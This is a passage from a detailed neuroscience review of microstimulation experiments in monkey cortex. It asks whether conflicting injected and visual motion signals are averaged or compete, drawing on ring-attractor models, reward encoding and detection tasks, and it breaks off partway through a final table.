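Nichols and Newsome (2002) also had monkeys judge direction, but didn't limit their answers to eight categories. The monkeys watched dots for one second inside a ring, then looked at the point on the ring towards which the dots had moved. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, in which Liu and Wang simulate this task, describes the dots as moving in one of eight directions at 80% coherence. The current shifted the monkeys' reports even though the motion was strong and vivid. Nichols and Newsome also obtained the effect when a monkey answered with its hand, so it doesn't depend on the eye-movement system.

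To compare averaging with winner-take-all, they marked two directions on the ring. One was the monkey's median report for the 80% dots without any current. The other was its median report when the current accompanied completely random dots. These two medians bound a wedge, and the index $R$ measures how many reports fall inside it when the monkey receives both signals:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of reports inside the wedge}}{0.5}$$

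If the monkey averages, nearly all of its reports fall inside the wedge and $R$ is about 2. Under winner-take-all, the reports scatter around the two medians, so about half of each cluster falls inside the wedge and $R$ is about 1.

$R$ was close to 2 when the two directions were close together and approached 1 as they became opposite. According to Liu and Wang, it plateaued between 1 and 2 at intermediate separations. Nichols and Newsome concluded that neurons with preferred directions up to 140° apart could cooperate to shape a monkey's report, while neurons with nearly opposite preferences competed.

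The monkeys' reports are most informative when the directions of the two signals are far apart. MT neurons respond to a broad range of directions, and Liu and Wang put the typical width of a tuning curve at about 90°, measured at half its height. Signals with similar directions therefore excite many of the same neurons. If each signal produces a Gaussian hill of activity with a standard deviation of 40°, equal hills less than 80° apart add up to a single hill that peaks in between. A readout that picked the highest peak would then report an intermediate direction, just as averaging would. The current probably excites a narrower range of neurons than the dots do, so the exact limit is uncertain. But at 135° the peaks should be separate, and picking one of them would not easily explain intermediate reports.

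Intermediate values of $R$ are harder to interpret. If a monkey averages on a fraction $p$ of trials and follows a single signal on the rest, then

$$R = 2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$$

so an $R$ of 1.35 would mean averaging on 35% of trials. However, averaging on *every* trial can give nearly the same value if the current has a small weight. Suppose all the reports aim for a point 6° inside the wedge from the dots' median, with a standard deviation of 15°. About 66% then fall inside the wedge, and $R$ is 1.31.

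An $R$ of 1 is ambiguous too. A monkey that ignored the current would place half its reports on each side of the dots' median, which would also give an $R$ of 1 if the wedge was wide enough. When the two directions are nearly opposite, the wedge covers almost half the ring, so even random reports would give an $R$ of about 1. Evidence for winner-take-all must include a second cluster of reports near the stimulated direction.

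### Conflict between two natural signals

Competition in these experiments might be a side effect of the electrode. Testing this requires a control in which both signals come through the eyes, such as the pursuit experiments with two moving spots. In those experiments, single trials clustered around the average. Lisberger and Ferrera also fitted a separate weight for each of eight target directions in seven experiments, where 0.5 means equal averaging and 0 or 1 means winner-take-all. The 56 weights ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

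Averaging was difficult to prevent. In another experiment, Lisberger and Ferrera made the target three times as wide as the distractor and always moved it horizontally, so the two monkeys could have learned which spot to follow. After more than a hundred repetitions in a day, the distractor's direction still strongly affected the first part of the movement. In their earlier work, a colour cue did produce winner-take-all pursuit, but pursuit started 30 to 50 milliseconds later when the distractor moved in nearly the opposite direction. The monkeys could apparently select one spot if they had a clear enough cue and a little more time.

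Two separate spots are not a perfect match for stimulation, because the current acts on neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field as the target. Superimposed patterns come closer. Fallah and Reynolds (2012), in *Contrast Dependence of Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements following a Saccade*, showed two monkeys one or two patterns of dots in a single circular window. The monkeys earned juice for looking at the window and didn't have to follow either pattern, but their eyes drifted with the motion anyway. With one pattern, the drift relative to the dots' speed followed a saturating curve:

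$$G(c) = G_{\max}\,\frac{c^n}{c^n + c_{50}^{\,n}}$$

Here $c$ is contrast and $c_{50}$ is the contrast that gives half the maximum drift. Adding a second pattern that moved the opposite way shifted this curve to the right, as if $c_{50}$ had increased, and a stronger second pattern shifted it further. When the two patterns had equal contrast, the eyes hardly drifted. Fallah and Reynolds found that the eye velocities at full contrast formed a single peak around zero, which shows that the monkeys were not following one pattern on some trials and the other pattern on the rest. When the contrasts differed, the eyes followed the stronger pattern. Fallah and Reynolds suggest that divisive normalization accounts for both outcomes.

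*Sensory versus motor loci for integration of multiple motion signals* compares overlapping and separate stimuli. When two patches of moving dots overlapped, the brighter patch suppressed the dimmer one, and pursuit became winner-take-all once the brightness ratio reached 8. When the patches or spots were in separate places, the suppression was much weaker and pursuit stayed close to equal averaging. Human judgements of motion showed the same suppression, but only for overlapping patches. The paper attributes the suppression to local inhibition in visual cortex, and the combination of separate stimuli to a later stage closer to the choice of an action.

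Two natural signals can therefore produce either outcome. Winner-take-all under stimulation doesn't need an explanation specific to electrodes, since it might occur because the injected signal is much stronger or weaker than the visual signal at the same location.

It may also be hard to make the two signals equally strong. In the same experiments, the responses to each patch alone did not explain why the bright patch dominated. One of Lisberger and Ferrera's monkeys gave more weight to a spot moving at 5° per second than to one at 20° per second, although the faster spot evoked much larger eye accelerations when it appeared alone. An experimenter who adjusts a current until its effect alone matches that of the dots could still find that one signal far outweighs the other when both are present.

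For the ring task, a matching control would superimpose two fields of dots at the separations that Nichols and Newsome used. Even then, Liu and Wang expect conflict between two fields of dots to differ somewhat from conflict between dots and a current. In their simulation, they assume that a current activates a narrower range of MT neurons than dots do and inhibits others through neighbouring cells.

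### What happens to the losing signal

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) measured response times to test whether the current has an effect even when a monkey chooses the dots' direction. They again used two lights, but let two monkeys answer whenever they were ready, with the dots and the current continuing until the eyes moved. Stimulation significantly biased choices at 15 of 20 sites, and they analyzed only those 15. On average, the current biased choices as much as adding 13.7% coherence to the dots would have in one monkey, and 27.7% in the other. Even so, the monkeys chose the null direction on about a third of stimulated trials.

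For the same dots, null choices took longer with the current than without it, by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other. Preferred-direction choices came 39 and 37 milliseconds sooner. The same pattern held for errors. If the current had determined the decision on some trials and done nothing on the others, null choices would have come only from the unaffected trials, and they would have taken as long as they did without the current. Since they took longer, the current evidently affected decisions even when the monkey chose the null direction.

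An independent race between the two directions doesn't explain the delay either. In such a race, each direction accumulates its own evidence and the first to reach a threshold wins. Speeding up the preferred direction would eliminate many of the slower null choices, because the preferred direction would now finish first. The null choices that remained would be *faster* on average. Ditterich and colleagues propose instead that each side accumulates a difference. If $P$ and $N$ are the firing rates of MT neurons that prefer the two directions, the evidence is

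$$E_{\text{preferred}} = P - N, \qquad E_{\text{null}} = N - P$$

For instance, if $N$ is 30 spikes per second and $P$ is 20, the evidence for the null direction grows at 10 per second. A current that adds 5 to $P$ reduces this rate to 5, so the monkey may still choose the null direction but will usually take longer.

Choices and response times gave similar estimates of the current's strength. Based on response times, the current was equivalent to 11.6% and 17.4% coherence in the two monkeys. These estimates were somewhat lower than those based on choices, but the two had a correlation of 0.97 across sites. One monkey was also slightly faster on stimulated trials than the strength of the evidence would predict. Ditterich and colleagues suggest that the current may also have excited some null-preferring neurons. This would add noise to the difference, so the total would tend to reach its threshold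 sooner.

These results show how a system can combine two signals and still give an answer that follows only one of them. This weakens but doesn't overturn the inference from one-or-the-other choices in the eight-light task. Ditterich and colleagues tested only opposite directions, where subtracting one signal from the other is enough to combine them, so their results don't settle how MT signals 90° apart combine before a choice among eight lights.

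Some injected signals seem to go largely unused, as in DeAngelis and Newsome's depth-tuning study. In one monkey, the current had an effect equivalent to 38.7% coherence at a site with weak disparity tuning, but no significant effect at a site with strong tuning. The correlation between the strength of disparity tuning and the size of the effect was −0.69 and −0.52 in the two monkeys that showed this pattern, and −0.03 in the third.

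Poor direction signals are an unlikely explanation. DeAngelis and Newsome checked 571 other MT recordings and found no significant relation between disparity tuning and direction tuning. They also tested one of the two affected monkeys on a depth task, and there the sites with strong disparity tuning had the larger effects. These sites could therefore influence behaviour, though not much in the direction task. *A causal role for V5/MT neurons coding motion-disparity conjunctions* (2013) extends this to judging which way an ambiguous cylinder appears to rotate, which requires information about both motion and disparity.

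DeAngelis and Newsome think the monkeys had learned different strategies. The monkey that seemed to use both kinds of site was also better at the direction task without any current, with an average threshold of 16.1% coherence compared with 21.5% and 22.8% for the other two. Three monkeys are too few to establish that using more sites caused the better performance. If an experimenter stimulated a site with strong disparity tuning in one of the other two, the monkey might follow the dots every time. The experimenter might mistake this for winner-take-all, when later stages were giving that site almost no weight.

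### Why the same area gave different answers

Angular separation explains only part of the disagreement. The ring reports changed from intermediate directions to competition as the signals moved apart, so experiments at 60° and 170° could support different rules in the same monkey. But averaging was still the most common result when Groh and colleagues' targets moved in the null direction, 180° from the direction of the injected signal. Fallah and Reynolds' opposing patterns, also 180° apart, cancelled.

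The response format probably matters more in these cases. A monkey that follows a target with its eyes can express the average of two opposite velocities by moving them slowly or keeping them still. A monkey that reports direction on a ring can't answer "no motion", so it must choose a direction even when opposite signals nearly cancel, and averaging can then produce two clusters of reports. With eight lights, the monkey must also round its answer to the nearest light, and training on eight categories may encourage competition between them. Nichols and Newsome wanted to avoid imposing such categories.

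Even without electrical stimulation, the same visual input can affect eye tracking and perceptual judgements differently. *Tracking and perceiving diverse motion signals* used a patch of dots that drifted across the screen while the dots inside it moved in another direction. People's pursuit eye movements were biased towards the dots' internal motion, but their perceptual reports were unbiased on average, and more than half of the observers may have had a perceptual bias in the opposite direction. Biases in pursuit and perception were still correlated across people, which suggests some shared early processing. In *Motion direction biases around the clock*, a frequently repeated direction attracted pursuit but seemed to repel perceptual judgements.

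This makes it reasonable for pursuit to average the injected signal with the natural one, even though the two compete in a perceptual judgement. But pursuit is also much faster. Lisberger and Ferrera measured it within about 200 milliseconds of the start of motion, while Nichols and Newsome's monkeys watched for a full second, which gives competition more time to develop. No two of the main stimulation experiments differ in just one of these respects. A cleaner test would stimulate the same site at the same current in the same monkey, with pursuit required on some trials and a report on the ring on others.

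### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The monkeys' behaviour doesn't reveal where the two signals interact. Many of Lisberger and Ferrera's pairs of spots fell on opposite sides of the visual field, which project to opposite hemispheres, so the averaging they found almost certainly happens after MT. But in the stimulation experiments, the current and the dots drive the same patch of MT, so they could already interact there through local inhibition. Nichols and Newsome didn't record neurons in MT or in the areas that receive its output, so their results are compatible with competition in either place.

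Nor does an intermediate report show that the brain computes a vector average. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) note that the standard winner-take-all and population-vector readouts are only two of the available strategies, and usually not the best ones. Consider a readout that asks which single direction would make the observed spikes most likely. Suppose neuron $i$ fires $r_i$ spikes, has preferred direction $\theta_i$, and has an expected spike count proportional to $e^{\kappa\cos(\theta - \theta_i)}$. If the preferred directions are evenly spaced and the spike counts have Poisson noise, the log-likelihood of direction $\theta$ is

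$$\log L(\theta) = \kappa \sum_i r_i \cos(\theta - \theta_i) + \text{constant}$$

This is highest in the direction of $\sum_i r_i\,u(\theta_i)$, the direction of the vector average. A system that compares all possible directions and picks one therefore gives exactly the same reports here as a system that averages. They differ in that the first system involves competition, which is between hypotheses about the direction rather than between individual neurons.

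Finally, choices alone can't separate the strength of the injected signal from the weight that later stages give it. If a site contributes $w\,a$ to a decision, where $a$ is the activity that the current adds and $w$ is the readout weight, then doubling $a$ and halving $w$ leaves the behaviour unchanged. DeAngelis and Newsome's results give reason to suspect that $w$ differs between sites, and $a$ is hard to predict because of the spread and inhibition that accompany a current. Equivalent coherence measures only the product $w\,a$. To separate the two, experimenters would need to record how much activity the current adds on the same trials, ideally also in the areas that read MT.

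## Why stimulation averages in some cases and selects a winner in others

Nichols and Newsome's monkeys reported intermediate directions when the dots and the current signalled similar directions, but chose one direction or the other when the signals were nearly opposite. The simulations in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* show that a circuit with a single, fixed readout can produce both outcomes, so the brain needn't switch between two ways of reading MT.

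### Bumps of activity on a ring

Liu and Wang simulated a network of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons. The network models a brain area that receives signals from MT, such as the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons fire faster as a monkey gathers evidence for looking at a certain place. Each excitatory neuron has a preferred direction of motion, and these directions cover the full circle.

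Excitation in the network is mostly local because neurons with similar preferred directions excite each other more strongly. This extra strength falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 14°, so it drops to about 14% of its peak for neurons 28° apart. All the excitatory neurons drive the inhibitory ones, which suppress the whole ring. Most of the excitation fades slowly, with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, so the network can accumulate evidence.

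If only the dots are present, neurons that prefer directions near the dots' direction start to fire, excite their neighbours and suppress the rest of the ring through the inhibitory neurons. This produces a single hill of activity, or bump, at the dots' direction. The current alone produces a narrower bump at the stimulated site's preferred direction. A pattern that a network settles into is called an attractor, and this network is called a ring attractor because its bump can form anywhere on a circle.

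What happens when both signals arrive depends on how far apart they are. Two equations leave out nearly all of the simulation's detail but show why. Let $x_1$ be the activity of the neurons that the dots drive, and $x_2$ the activity of those that the current drives:

$$\tau\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + a x_1 - b x_2 + I_1, \qquad \tau\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + a x_2 - b x_1 + I_2$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the inputs, $a$ is how strongly each group excites itself, $b$ is the net inhibition that each group receives from the other, and $\tau$ sets the speed. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the difference $D = x_1 - x_2$:

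$$\tau\frac{dD}{dt} = (a + b - 1)\,D + (I_1 - I_2)$$

If $a + b$ is less than 1, the difference between the two groups' activity settles at a fixed value. With equal inputs that value is zero, so both groups stay equally active. If $a + b$ is greater than 1, any difference grows until one group falls silent, and with equal inputs noise determines which. Groups with similar preferred directions excite each other directly, which offsets some of the shared inhibition and keeps $b$ small. For example, with $a = 0.6$, both groups can stay active when $b = 0.2$, but only one does when $b = 0.7$.

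Even opposite directions don't always compete. When Liu and Wang simulated the two-light task, the lights drove two bumps 180° apart, which coexisted until the dots appeared. The input from the lights was strong enough to saturate the slow excitation, so that excitation couldn't strengthen one bump relative to the other. Competition started once the input from the lights weakened.

### One readout, two outcomes

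The simulated monkey always reports the direction of the population vector when the dots disappear. This vector weights each neuron's preferred direction by its firing rate. Liu and Wang kept the current's direction at 90° and varied the direction of the dots. With the dots at 160°, 70° away, the two inputs overlapped enough to form a single bump of activity at about 125°, and every estimate fell between the two signals. With the dots at 270°, directly opposite the current's direction, two bumps formed and one suppressed the other. Both were still visible at the end in only 15 of 1,800 trials.

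In between, the outcome varied from trial to trial. With the dots at 200°, one example trial ended with a single bump near 90° and another with a single bump near 200°. In a third, both bumps remained and the population vector pointed to 174°. Liu and Wang counted a trial as averaging if the estimate was more than 10° from both signals. By this measure, the network averaged on more than 80% of trials at a separation of 80°, on fewer than 10% beyond 100°, and on fewer than 5% beyond 150°.

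Intermediate estimates therefore arise in two ways in this model. At 70° the circuit merges the signals, and a readout that picked the most active neuron would give much the same estimate. At 110° the circuit sometimes leaves both signals intact and the readout merges them. On those trials, picking the most active neuron would give a direction close to one of the two signals. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether the circuit held a single bump halfway between the signals or two surviving bumps.

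The network also reproduced the curve of $R$, the index of how many reports fall between the two signals, including a plateau at about 1.35 for intermediate separations. Liu and Wang attribute the plateau to a mixture of averaging and winner-take-all trials, and think their count of averaging trials confirms this. But the two measures don't agree very well. If 10% of trials average and the rest scatter evenly around the two signals, $R$ is only 1.1. An $R$ of 1.35 means about 68% of the estimates lie between the signals. If the plateau extends beyond 100°, as it seems to, many of the estimates counted as winner-take-all must be shifted a few degrees towards the losing signal.

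Liu and Wang also chose some parameter values to reproduce $R$, so the match is partly a result of fitting. Their network for the two-light task had stronger overall inhibition and broader local excitation (a standard deviation of 18°). The simulation shows that a circuit of this kind *can* produce the monkeys' pattern, but the match is only modest evidence that the brain contains such a circuit.

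A better test is the effect of viewing time, which Liu and Wang did not fit to data. When they extended the stimulus from 1 second to 2, $R$ generally fell, and it was below 1.15 at separations of 110° or more. The simplified equations show why. With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.7$ and $\tau$ at 100 milliseconds, a small difference between the groups grows about 20-fold in 1 second and 400-fold in 2, until one group falls silent. A trial that still has two bumps after 1 second will therefore usually have one after 2. An experimenter could test this by varying only how long the current and dots last. If the brain instead switched between two readouts according to separation alone, extra time should make little difference.

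Other recurrent networks behave similarly. In *Synaptic ring attractor* (2024), two cues 57° apart produced a stable peak about 22° from one of them, close to a weighted average, while cues in large conflict produced a peak near the stronger one. *Task-Dependent Modulation of the Sensorimotor Transformation for Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements* reports that monkeys' pursuit of moving targets can fall anywhere between averaging and winner-take-all. Winner-take-all pursuit appeared only when the targets' images did not move along a line through the centre of gaze. A simple recurrent network reproduced the whole range using a bias towards one target, competitive inhibition and normalization.

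These models undercut Salzman and Newsome's inference that choices following one signal or the other imply a winner-take-all readout. In Liu and Wang's network, the readout averages on every trial. When the two signals are far apart, the reports still follow only one of them, because the circuit removes the losing signal before the readout. Even if the brain works differently, this counterexample shows that the outcome doesn't identify the readout.

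### Separable and joint encoding

Liu and Wang's explanation concerns signals that enter through MT and meet in a later area. Ruff and colleagues tested what happens when the current goes directly into a later area, the dlPFC. Their two monkeys reported the direction of moving dots on a ring. The amount of juice they received depended on the accuracy of the report, and the colour of the chosen part of the ring scaled that amount up or down or left it unchanged. Over 27 sessions and 41,106 choices, the reports changed smoothly with the dots' direction but were biased towards the parts of the ring that earned more juice.

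Both areas contained information about motion and reward, but they differed in how they combined it, which Ruff and colleagues call the information's format. We can describe the activity of $n$ neurons as a point in $n$-dimensional space. In separable encoding, a change in motion and a change in reward move this point along different dimensions, whereas in joint encoding those dimensions overlap.

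For example, let $m$ be a motion signal and $q$ a reward signal, both whole numbers. A separable code could store the pair $(m, q)$, so a later stage could recover the motion from the first number whatever the reward. A joint code could store only the sum $m + q$. A value of 3 might then mean strong motion with no reward bonus ($3 + 0$) or weak motion with a large one ($1 + 2$). The sum is less useful for judging motion, but it may be all a monkey needs to decide where to look.

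Ruff and colleagues compared the areas by measuring the angle between the dimension along which activity varied most with motion and the one along which it varied most with reward. In 15 sessions with simultaneous recordings, the angle was larger in MT than in dlPFC, so MT encoded motion and reward more separably. Recording one neuron at a time would not have revealed this difference. In their simulations, each neuron's response to motion grew or shrank with reward by a partly random amount, and different random draws from the same distribution produced both separable and joint codes.

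### The network that made the predictions

To find out how stimulation should affect each kind of code, Ruff and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network with two modules. The MT-like module received the motion and the locations of the high-reward and low-reward regions, and learned to output the two independently. They then froze its connections and passed its motion output, along with the reward locations, to a dlPFC-like module, which learned to estimate the reward for every possible choice. The network chose the direction with the highest estimate. After training, the MT-like module encoded motion and reward separably, while the dlPFC-like module encoded them jointly.

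Activating units in the MT-like module pulled the network's choices towards those units' preferred direction, as long as that direction was less than about 150° from the dots' direction. Activating units in the dlPFC-like module made the network choose the dots' direction on some trials and the units' preferred direction on others, and almost never a direction in between. Reward changed the effect of activation in the dlPFC-like module but not in the MT-like one.

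The monkeys' reports matched these predictions. Stimulation at 50 MT sites shifted reports to directions between the dots' direction and each site's preferred direction. Stimulation at 33 dlPFC sites produced two clusters of reports, one at the site's preferred direction and the other where the monkey would have looked without stimulation. The dlPFC effect was much larger when the site's preferred direction coincided with the high-reward region, while the MT effect did not depend strongly on reward.

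In the main experiment, MT stimulation led to averaging at every separation between the directions. This fits poorly with Liu and Wang's network, which picks a winner on more than 90% of trials beyond 100°. Ruff and colleagues suggest that the reward scaling explains the difference, because it gave the monkeys a reason to shift their reports away from the motion evidence. In some MT sessions without reward scaling, winner-take-all occasionally returned when the directions were more than 150° apart. This brings their results closer to Nichols and Newsome's and shows that the outcome of stimulating MT depends on the task.

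Liu and Wang's model can accommodate this, because they suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain could move a circuit such as LIP between modes of operation. For example, weaker inhibition would let two bumps of activity coexist for longer. But if inhibition can change with every new task, the model can fit almost any outcome, so researchers need to measure the strength of the competition independently.

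### What the controls rule out

It is unlikely that the two areas differed only because the current overpowered the dots in dlPFC but not in MT, since the difference persisted when Ruff and colleagues lowered the coherence of the dots.

A second control tested whether the location of the receptive fields mattered. In most sessions, the MT neurons' receptive fields covered the dots, whereas the dlPFC neurons responded to places on the target ring. Stimulating *any* neurons that represent the ring might make a monkey look at one point on it. To test this, Ruff and colleagues arranged the display in some sessions so that the MT receptive fields covered the ring instead of the dots. Stimulating MT then neither biased the reports systematically nor produced winner-take-all behavior.

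This rules out the simplest version of the worry, but it doesn't make MT and dlPFC equivalent. An MT neuron whose receptive field lies on the ring still signals motion, and there was no motion there to judge. A dlPFC neuron that responds to a place on the ring may help plan an eye movement to that place. The current might have injected something like "look here" in dlPFC and something like "the dots are moving this way" in MT.

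### Is the format the cause?

Ruff and colleagues conclude that a population's format and its function are causally linked. Their stimulation does show that the two areas affect choices differently. However, the researchers compared areas that differ in other ways besides format, and they did not manipulate the format itself.

The network doesn't isolate format either. Its two modules also differ in inputs, training and order, and the network chooses the direction with the highest expected reward. Suppose the expected reward has a peak of 10 at the dots' direction, and stimulating the dlPFC-like module adds a separate peak at another direction. A new peak of 9 wouldn't change the choice, but a peak of 11 would switch it to the new direction. Directions in between are never chosen as long as the peaks stay separate. Stimulating the MT-like module can instead shift the motion estimate before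 the second module computes any rewards, so the rewards have a single peak at the shifted direction. Picking the maximum could therefore explain both outcomes, with the modules' order determining which one occurs. A stronger test would train networks whose final modules have the same position and readout but differ in format.

The argument also doesn't explain why a code's format would determine the outcome. "Separable" and "joint" describe how an area combines motion with reward, while averaging and winner-take-all describe what happens when two directions conflict. A separable code could keep reward on its own dimensions and still make rival directions compete, as they do on Liu and Wang's ring, and a joint code could add a reward bonus to a motion signal and still combine two motion signals smoothly. Something else must connect the format to the outcome, such as the circuitry that produces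 both.

Recurrence could plausibly explain the difference. Liu and Wang describe parietal and prefrontal cortex as strongly recurrent, with connections that support both memory and decisions. If the dots have already formed a bump of activity in dlPFC when a current creates another there, the two bumps will compete if they are far enough apart. A current in MT acts earlier, on broadly tuned neurons that the dots are also driving, so the two signals can merge before they reach a competitive circuit. If this explanation is right, dlPFC stimulation should also produce intermediate reports when the two directions are close enough for the bumps to merge. The format explanation has no obvious implication for separation, so testing finely spaced small separations in dlPFC would help distinguish the two explanations, provided the reports are precise enough to tell one cluster from two.

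### Whether reward changes the effect of the current

The difference in how reward affected the two areas seems to be separate evidence for the format explanation, though part of that difference could follow from the outcomes themselves. If motion and reward occupy different dimensions in MT, a current that changes the motion signal should not change the reward signal.

Suppose a monkey chooses between the dots' direction and a dlPFC site's preferred direction, and that the dots, the current and the reward each add to the log-odds of choosing the site's direction. The dots contribute −3 and the current +1. Reward contributes +2 if the site's direction brings a larger reward and −2 if it brings a smaller one.

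| Reward at the site's direction | Log-odds without and with the current | Choices of the site's direction | Effect of the current |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −1 and 0 | 27% and 50% | 23 percentage points |
| Low | −5 and −4 | 0.7% and 1.8% | 1 percentage point |

The current contributes the same amount in both rows, but its measured effect is about 20 times larger when the reward is high. Ruff and colleagues measured effects as differences in the proportion of choices, so simple addition would predict a strong dependence on reward for all-or-none reports. If reward and current instead each shifted a graded report by a fixed angle, the current's effect would be the same whatever the reward. The two-cluster reports and the reward effect in dlPFC may therefore have a single cause. Expressing the dlPFC results in log-odds would help separate a real interaction from an apparent one caused by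 measuring proportions.

The weak influence of reward in MT also seems to conflict with *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues, 2015), which found that reward changed the effect of MT stimulation. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Ruff and colleagues report no *strong* dependence on reward, and they could decode reward from MT themselves. How the monkey reports its judgment may also matter. When it must choose between alternatives, reward can change the measured effect of an MT current for the reason in the table, even if MT represents motion and reward entirely separately.

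How an experimenter offers the reward could also matter. A bonus for one direction mainly gives the monkey a reason to favor that direction, while a larger reward for every correct answer may change how carefully it uses the visual evidence. Later stages must combine motion and reward to produce a choice, and reward can change the effect of stimulation there even if MT's code is separable. An interaction therefore doesn't prove that the code is joint. Cicmil and Krug expected such interactions to vary with the stimulated area and with the stage at which the brain brings reward into the decision, which would make the stage as important as the code's format.

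### Parietal cortex as a third site

Comparing MT with LIP shows how much the stage can matter. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated 24 LIP sites in two monkeys. The monkeys judged which of two opposite directions the dots were moving in and could answer at any time. One of the two lights was in the stimulated neurons' response field, the part of the visual field those neurons represent, and the dots were outside it.

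The current made the monkeys choose that light slightly more often, as if it had added 2.1% coherence in one monkey and 1.0% in the other. It also made those choices faster and the opposite choices slower. The slowing appeared at 23 of the 24 sites, and in the first monkey it was equivalent to adding 7.7% coherence. No single amount of added motion can account for both this slowing and the 2.1% effect on choices, so the equivalence between stimulation and added motion that works well for MT fails in LIP.

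Hanks and colleagues explained this with a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds. In each small step of time, the accumulated evidence $x$ changes by

$$\Delta x = kC + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the coherence and $k$ is the monkey's sensitivity. The decision ends when $x$ reaches $+A$ for one light or, in the simplest case, $-A$ for the other. A current could change the evidence arriving at each step, as extra motion would, or it could give $x$ a head start of a fixed size $z$.

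They fitted the model to one monkey that had received stimulation in both areas. MT stimulation acted like 9.3% extra coherence, with no measurable head start. LIP stimulation acted like a head start of 16.9% of the distance to the bound, and added almost nothing to the incoming evidence. When the motion is completely random and the bounds are equally far away, the chance of reaching the upper bound first is

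$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2A}$$

which gives 58% for this head start. The MT effect is larger because it accumulates. With the fitted values, 300 milliseconds of MT stimulation would move $x$ about 38% of the way to the bound, and longer stimulation would move it further.

The size of the LIP effect is also about what one would expect. Hanks and colleagues estimated that the current in MT was equivalent to about 5 extra spikes per second. In the same monkey, the firing rate of LIP neurons rose from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision. An extra 5 would be 18.5% of that 27-spike rise, close to the 16.9% from the fit. Hanks and colleagues call this comparison speculative because a current is unlikely to have identical effects in both areas.

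Stimulating an early stage and a later stage of the same process can produce different patterns of behaviour, even without any difference in how the areas combine motion with reward. This doesn't directly explain Ruff and colleagues' clusters, because the LIP experiment offered only two lights, but it makes their result less surprising. A current in dlPFC might give one place on the ring a head start in its competition with the place the dots favour, while a current in MT changes the evidence that feeds into that competition.

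In LIP, the results also count against a purely motor explanation. Hanks and colleagues interleaved trials on which the monkey waited and then looked at a single light. The current never triggered an eye movement, and it changed the average reaction time by less than 2 milliseconds. It slowed responses to the opposite light only when the monkey had a decision to make. So the injected signal affected decisions even when the monkey chose the opposite light, much as Ditterich and colleagues found in MT. An area's closeness to the response is not enough by itself to eliminate the influence of one of two conflicting signals.

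The comparison between LIP and MT has the same weakness as the one between dlPFC and MT. The MT neurons represented where the dots were, while the LIP neurons represented a place where the monkey might look. To distinguish the effect of format from that of closeness to the response, an experimenter would need an area close to the eye movement that keeps motion and reward relatively separate.

The frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to direct the eyes, may be a suitable site for this experiment. *Distinct involvements of the subthalamic nucleus subpopulations in reward-biased decision-making in monkeys* (2026) compares it with two structures deep in the brain, the subthalamic nucleus and the caudate nucleus. More neurons in the frontal eye field than in the other two reflected the monkey's choice, and fewer, while the monkey watched the dots, reflected which choice would bring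 the larger reward. These counts of single neurons don't establish the population's format, so the experimenter would first have to measure the angle between motion and reward there, as Ruff and colleagues did in MT and dlPFC. The current would also have to be too weak to trigger eye movements by itself. If the angle were large, the format explanation would predict intermediate reports from stimulation, whereas an explanation based on closeness to the response would predict reports in two clusters.

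## Detection experiments and maximum-like outcomes

A monkey that has to report a direction must reconcile signals that point different ways. In a detection task, it only reports whether a signal was present, so both signals support the same answer and experimenters can test whether two are easier to detect than one. Summation and independent detection both predict that they are, while the maximum rule predicts that two signals are no easier to detect than the better one alone.

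### Pairs of electrodes in primary visual cortex

Ghose and Maunsell (2012) carried out the two-site V1 experiment that Cicmil and Krug review. They trained monkeys to detect weak currents of up to about 25 microamperes, delivered through one electrode or two at once. Performance fitted summation when the electrodes were less than about 1 millimetre apart, and fitted the maximum rule only when they were farther apart.

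*Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds* (Cone, Ni and colleagues, 2018) describes a detection task from the same laboratory. The monkey hears two tones, each marking a quarter-second interval, and the current flows during one of the intervals. The monkey then looks up to choose the first interval or down to choose the second, so it can't improve its score by becoming more willing to report a current.

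The effect of distance makes saturation near the electrodes an unlikely explanation for the maximum-like results. If one current already drives the surrounding neurons as fast as they can fire, a second current nearby can't add much, but a distant one can still activate other neurons. Saturation therefore predicts a maximum-like result for close electrodes and a benefit for distant ones, the reverse of what Ghose and Maunsell found.

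The summation at short distances might occur in the tissue, before any neural computation. Two currents may together make a neuron fire even if each is too weak to do so alone. In *Reducing Behavioral Detection Thresholds per Electrode via Synchronous, Spatially-Dependent Intracortical Microstimulation*, simultaneous stimulation through two neighbouring contacts on one probe reduced the charge needed at each contact to 53–55% of the single-contact value. The total charge at threshold was only 7–10% higher than with one contact, almost as if all the charge had come from one place.

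Staggering the pulses prevents the currents from overlapping in time. Kim and colleagues tried this in the touch area and found no significant effect on thresholds. But they estimate that each current spread no more than 200 to 300 micrometres, so their electrodes may have activated mostly separate neurons even without staggering. With that spread, overlapping currents could explain summation in V1 between electrodes 400 micrometres apart, but could not very easily explain it at 800.

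### Several mechanisms, one score

Stimulating either of two sites alone might give 75% correct, which means the monkey detects each current on half of the trials after allowing for lucky guesses. If stimulating both sites together also gives 75%, the result fits the maximum rule exactly.

However, a brain that took the larger of two noisy signals on every trial would usually score above 75%, because the larger signal crosses a threshold whenever either signal does. If the noise at the two sites is independent, the monkey detects at least one current on 75% of trials and answers correctly on 87.5%, just as it would with two separate detectors. The score stays at 75% only if the sites share their noise, so that the monkey misses both currents on the same trials.

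Limited attention can also give 75% if the monkey can monitor only one site at a time and knows in advance where a single current will arrive. Normalization can give the same result if it holds the total signal at its single-site level. The table compares these predictions with those for two sites that differ in strength. The addition and normalization rows assume Gaussian noise.

| What happens when both sites are active | Each site gives 75% alone | Sites give 90% and 75% alone |
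|---|---|---|
| Signals add, and noise enters afterwards | 91% | 97% |
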